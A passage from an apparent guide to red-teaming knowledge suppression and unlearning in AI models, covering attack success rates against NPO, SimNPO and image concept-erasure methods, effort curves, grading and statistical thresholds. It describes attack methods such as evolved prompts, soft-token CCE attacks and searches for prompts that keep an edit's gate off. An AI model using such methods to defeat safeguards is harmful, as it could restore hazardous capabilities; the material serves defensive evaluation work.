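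Standard metrics didn't predict these results. On WMDP, NPO and SimNPO had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, and fine-tuning restored it almost equally quickly, but the evolved prompts succeeded nearly twice as often against NPO. On TOFU, where standard scores were again similar, SimNPO was the weaker method.

The highest figures are upper bounds on recovery, because the model that wrote the prompts had access to the hidden answer. It was instructed not to reveal the answer, but one published TOFU prompt names the city that the question asks for. On WMDP, the search stopped as soon as the correct option became the most likely one, so with many attempts it could succeed by chance. Ten independent guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 94% of the time. In another published example, the search changed the question so much that it was about something else.

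SimNPO's 33% suggests that the search can't make every model choose the right option, although the search would also fail on a model that keeps choosing the same letter. A red team that uses evolved prompts therefore needs the re-teaching controls described earlier, such as running the same search towards a wrong option.

Both studies tested unlearned models, not activation edits, so their percentages don't apply to suppression. But testing with plain questions is a weak check on suppression too, because it tries the edit only on wording its designer expected.

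### Why known attacks are not enough

Testing against a fixed list of attacks can be as misleading as testing only on plain prompts. Image generators show this clearly, because researchers have built and repeatedly attacked many methods for stopping them from drawing a chosen concept. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often each version still produced nudity on plain prompts and under three published attacks, UD, RAB and CCE.

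| Version | Plain prompts | UD | RAB | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 74.73% | 90.27% | 90.52% | 94.73% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05% | 3.40% | 0.00% | 66.31% |
| STEREO | 1.05% | 4.21% | 2.10% | 4.21% |
| BARRIER | 3.15% | 37.89% | 16.84% | 13.68% |

AdvUnlearn's developers trained it against attacks. It works on the text encoder, the part of the generator that turns a prompt into vectors (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025, *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*). A tester who ran only the UD and RAB attacks would have ranked AdvUnlearn above STEREO, but AdvUnlearn failed about two-thirds of the time under the CCE attack.

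Part of the difference comes from how much access to the model each attack assumes. UD and RAB search for prompts made of ordinary tokens, while CCE learns a new input vector for the concept, much like the soft tokens used against language models. If people can download the generator, the 66.31% means the suppression clearly failed. If they can only type prompts, it is a reason to look harder for typed prompts with the same effect.

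STEREO withstood all three attacks, but the comparison follows the test set-up from STEREO's own paper. Its developers had therefore already considered these attacks, so its low scores are weaker evidence that it would withstand a new one.

A red team testing an activation edit should include an adaptive attack based on how the edit works. For example, the team can look for requests that keep a gate off, or that express the topic through features the edit doesn't clamp. Any automated search has to run on the model with the edit switched on.

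### Measuring effort

A red team learns more from knowing when an attack starts to work than from knowing that some attack eventually does. It can therefore work upwards through the methods open to the stated user:

- plain questions, asked many times
- rewordings and published jailbreaks
- prompts filled with examples
- automated search against the edited model
- skilled people who can combine all of these for weeks

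The red team should try fine-tuning and countersteering only if the service offers them. The operator's own researchers can also run the diagnostic for other routes to the suppressed concept while the clamp is on. If they find one, the team should spend more time searching for a prompt that triggers it.

Clymer and colleagues measure effort by plotting how many requests from a fixed set each red-team member has fulfilled after each hour or day. Experts on the threat choose the requests. Bans would interrupt the work, so the people running the test leave accounts open, tell members when they would have been banned, and add the time it would take to get a replacement account. A separate team measures that time.

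The curve can then be turned into an estimate of risk. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards only slow the novice down:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here p is the chance that a project succeeds after a given time. Suppose a project needs 60 requests and a novice makes 6 a day. Without safeguards, the requests take 10 days. If getting round the suppression takes another 50 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success, and many novices would give up before then. But if the novice searches for two days and finds one prompt that works for every request, the project takes only 12 days.

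Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It suits threats that take many requests better than those where a few answers are enough. It is still useful for suppression because it distinguishes edits that users must defeat separately for each question from edits they can undo for every question at once.

The team's incentives also affect the curve. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them well for success, exclude anyone with shares in the company, and give them at least the information and resources that a real attacker would have. They would also keep the developer from training on the team's prompts, except through routine patching after release. An operator who chooses new features to suppress in response to the red team's prompts therefore needs fresh prompts for the next test.

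The red team must measure performance on benign tasks at the same strength, layer and gate threshold as in the attack tests. Otherwise an operator could report safety at a high strength and usefulness at a low one. The benign tasks should include harmless questions close to the suppressed topic, such as how vaccines work.

### Scoring the answers

The team should count a multiple-choice question as answered only if the model is right in all 24 orders of the four options. A model that always picks the longest option would still get credit whenever that option is correct, so the team also needs a comparison model that lacks the knowledge, or a version of the test without such clues. The sample size is the number of questions, not the number of orders.

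Multiple-choice questions test only recognition, so the team also needs open-ended requests. Clymer and colleagues grade each reply to such requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's reply). A fluent reply full of invented details should score near 0, but a check that only looks for refusals would count it as a successful attack.

Language models can do most of the grading if experts check a random sample of both the replies that the judge flags and those it passes. The experts shouldn't know which version of the model wrote a reply. Their corrections give a better estimate of the true rate:

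true rate = (share flagged × share of those that really help) + (share passed × share of those that really help)

If the judge flags 80% of replies, and experts find real help in 75% of the flagged ones and 10% of the rest, the corrected rate is (0.80 × 0.75) + (0.20 × 0.10) = 62%. This correction is only reliable if the experts check a large enough sample. If the judge agreed with them on 70 of 100 random cases, its estimated accuracy would be between about 60% and 79%, a far narrower range than 7 of 10 would give.

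Grading a model's replies doesn't measure what a person can do with them. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring harmful capability uplift, or how much more a user can do with a model than without it. A study of suppression could give a harmless laboratory-planning task to three groups, one without the model, one with the suppressed model and one with the unsuppressed model. If 10%, 15% and 40% of participants succeed, respectively, the unsuppressed model's uplift is 30 percentage points and suppression removes 25 of them. Such studies are slow and expensive, so they make most sense after cheaper tests have failed to undo the suppression.

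### How many attempts are enough

A run of failed attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 24 attempts, p_max is 11.7%, so a team whose attempts all fail still can't rule out an attack that works nearly one time in eight.

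| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 95 | 3.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the 16 questions left after the filter in the smaller TOFU audit. The third row probably applies to AdvUnlearn's score of 0.00%, since most of the percentages in that comparison correspond to whole-number counts out of 95.

Small rates matter because users can try again. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

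1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts at the same request are rarely independent, however. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, or that 1% of requests always succeed and the others never do. After 100 attempts at each request, the user would have succeeded on about 63% of requests in the first case and 1% in the second.

Rybak and colleagues' sampling results fall between these extremes. Against SimNPO on TOFU, ten samples per question revealed 18.5% of the answers. If every question had leaked at the same rate, 100 samples would have revealed 87%, but they revealed only 34.5% because some answers leaked easily and others hardly at all. A red team should therefore both repeat each request many times and try many different requests, since neither method can replace the other.

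NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, also warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a separate draft guide. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, that draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and advises against generalizing results beyond what a benchmark covers.

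### What should count as failure

The operator should set the threshold for failure before seeing any results. Clymer and colleagues set it at a level of expected harm, and their hypothetical developer doesn't release a model whose estimated risk exceeds it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is similar. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it requires providers to decide before a major deployment whether the risk is acceptable, and to reduce it if it isn't.

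The operator can express the harm it will tolerate as a maximum success rate at a stated level of effort. If the limit is 1% per attempt, suppression fails the test when five of 100 independent attempts succeed, because the true rate is then very probably above 1%. It passes if none of 299 attempts succeed. If none of 24 succeed, the result is inconclusive and the team has to continue testing.

Whatever the average rate, the edit should fail if one prompt restores useful answers to requests other than those used to tune it, or if the model gives even one useful answer to a request where one is enough to cause the harm. The edit also fails if it meets the limit only at a strength that makes the tutor useless for ordinary biology.

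A red team should treat recovery differently when it requires access the stated user doesn't have. If researchers can bring an answer back only by changing activations directly, the edit doesn't block every route to the answer, but a service that accepts only text may still meet its requirement. The operator would have to withdraw that conclusion if it released the weights or added steering controls.

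A passing result also becomes outdated. The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment because new jailbreaks appear, and Clymer and colleagues propose keeping a red team searching for them as long as the model is in use, including on black markets where attackers might buy prompts. In one of their simulations, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the limit, so a developer who could respond within one month had enough time. An operator who relies on suppression should also repeat the test after every change to the model.
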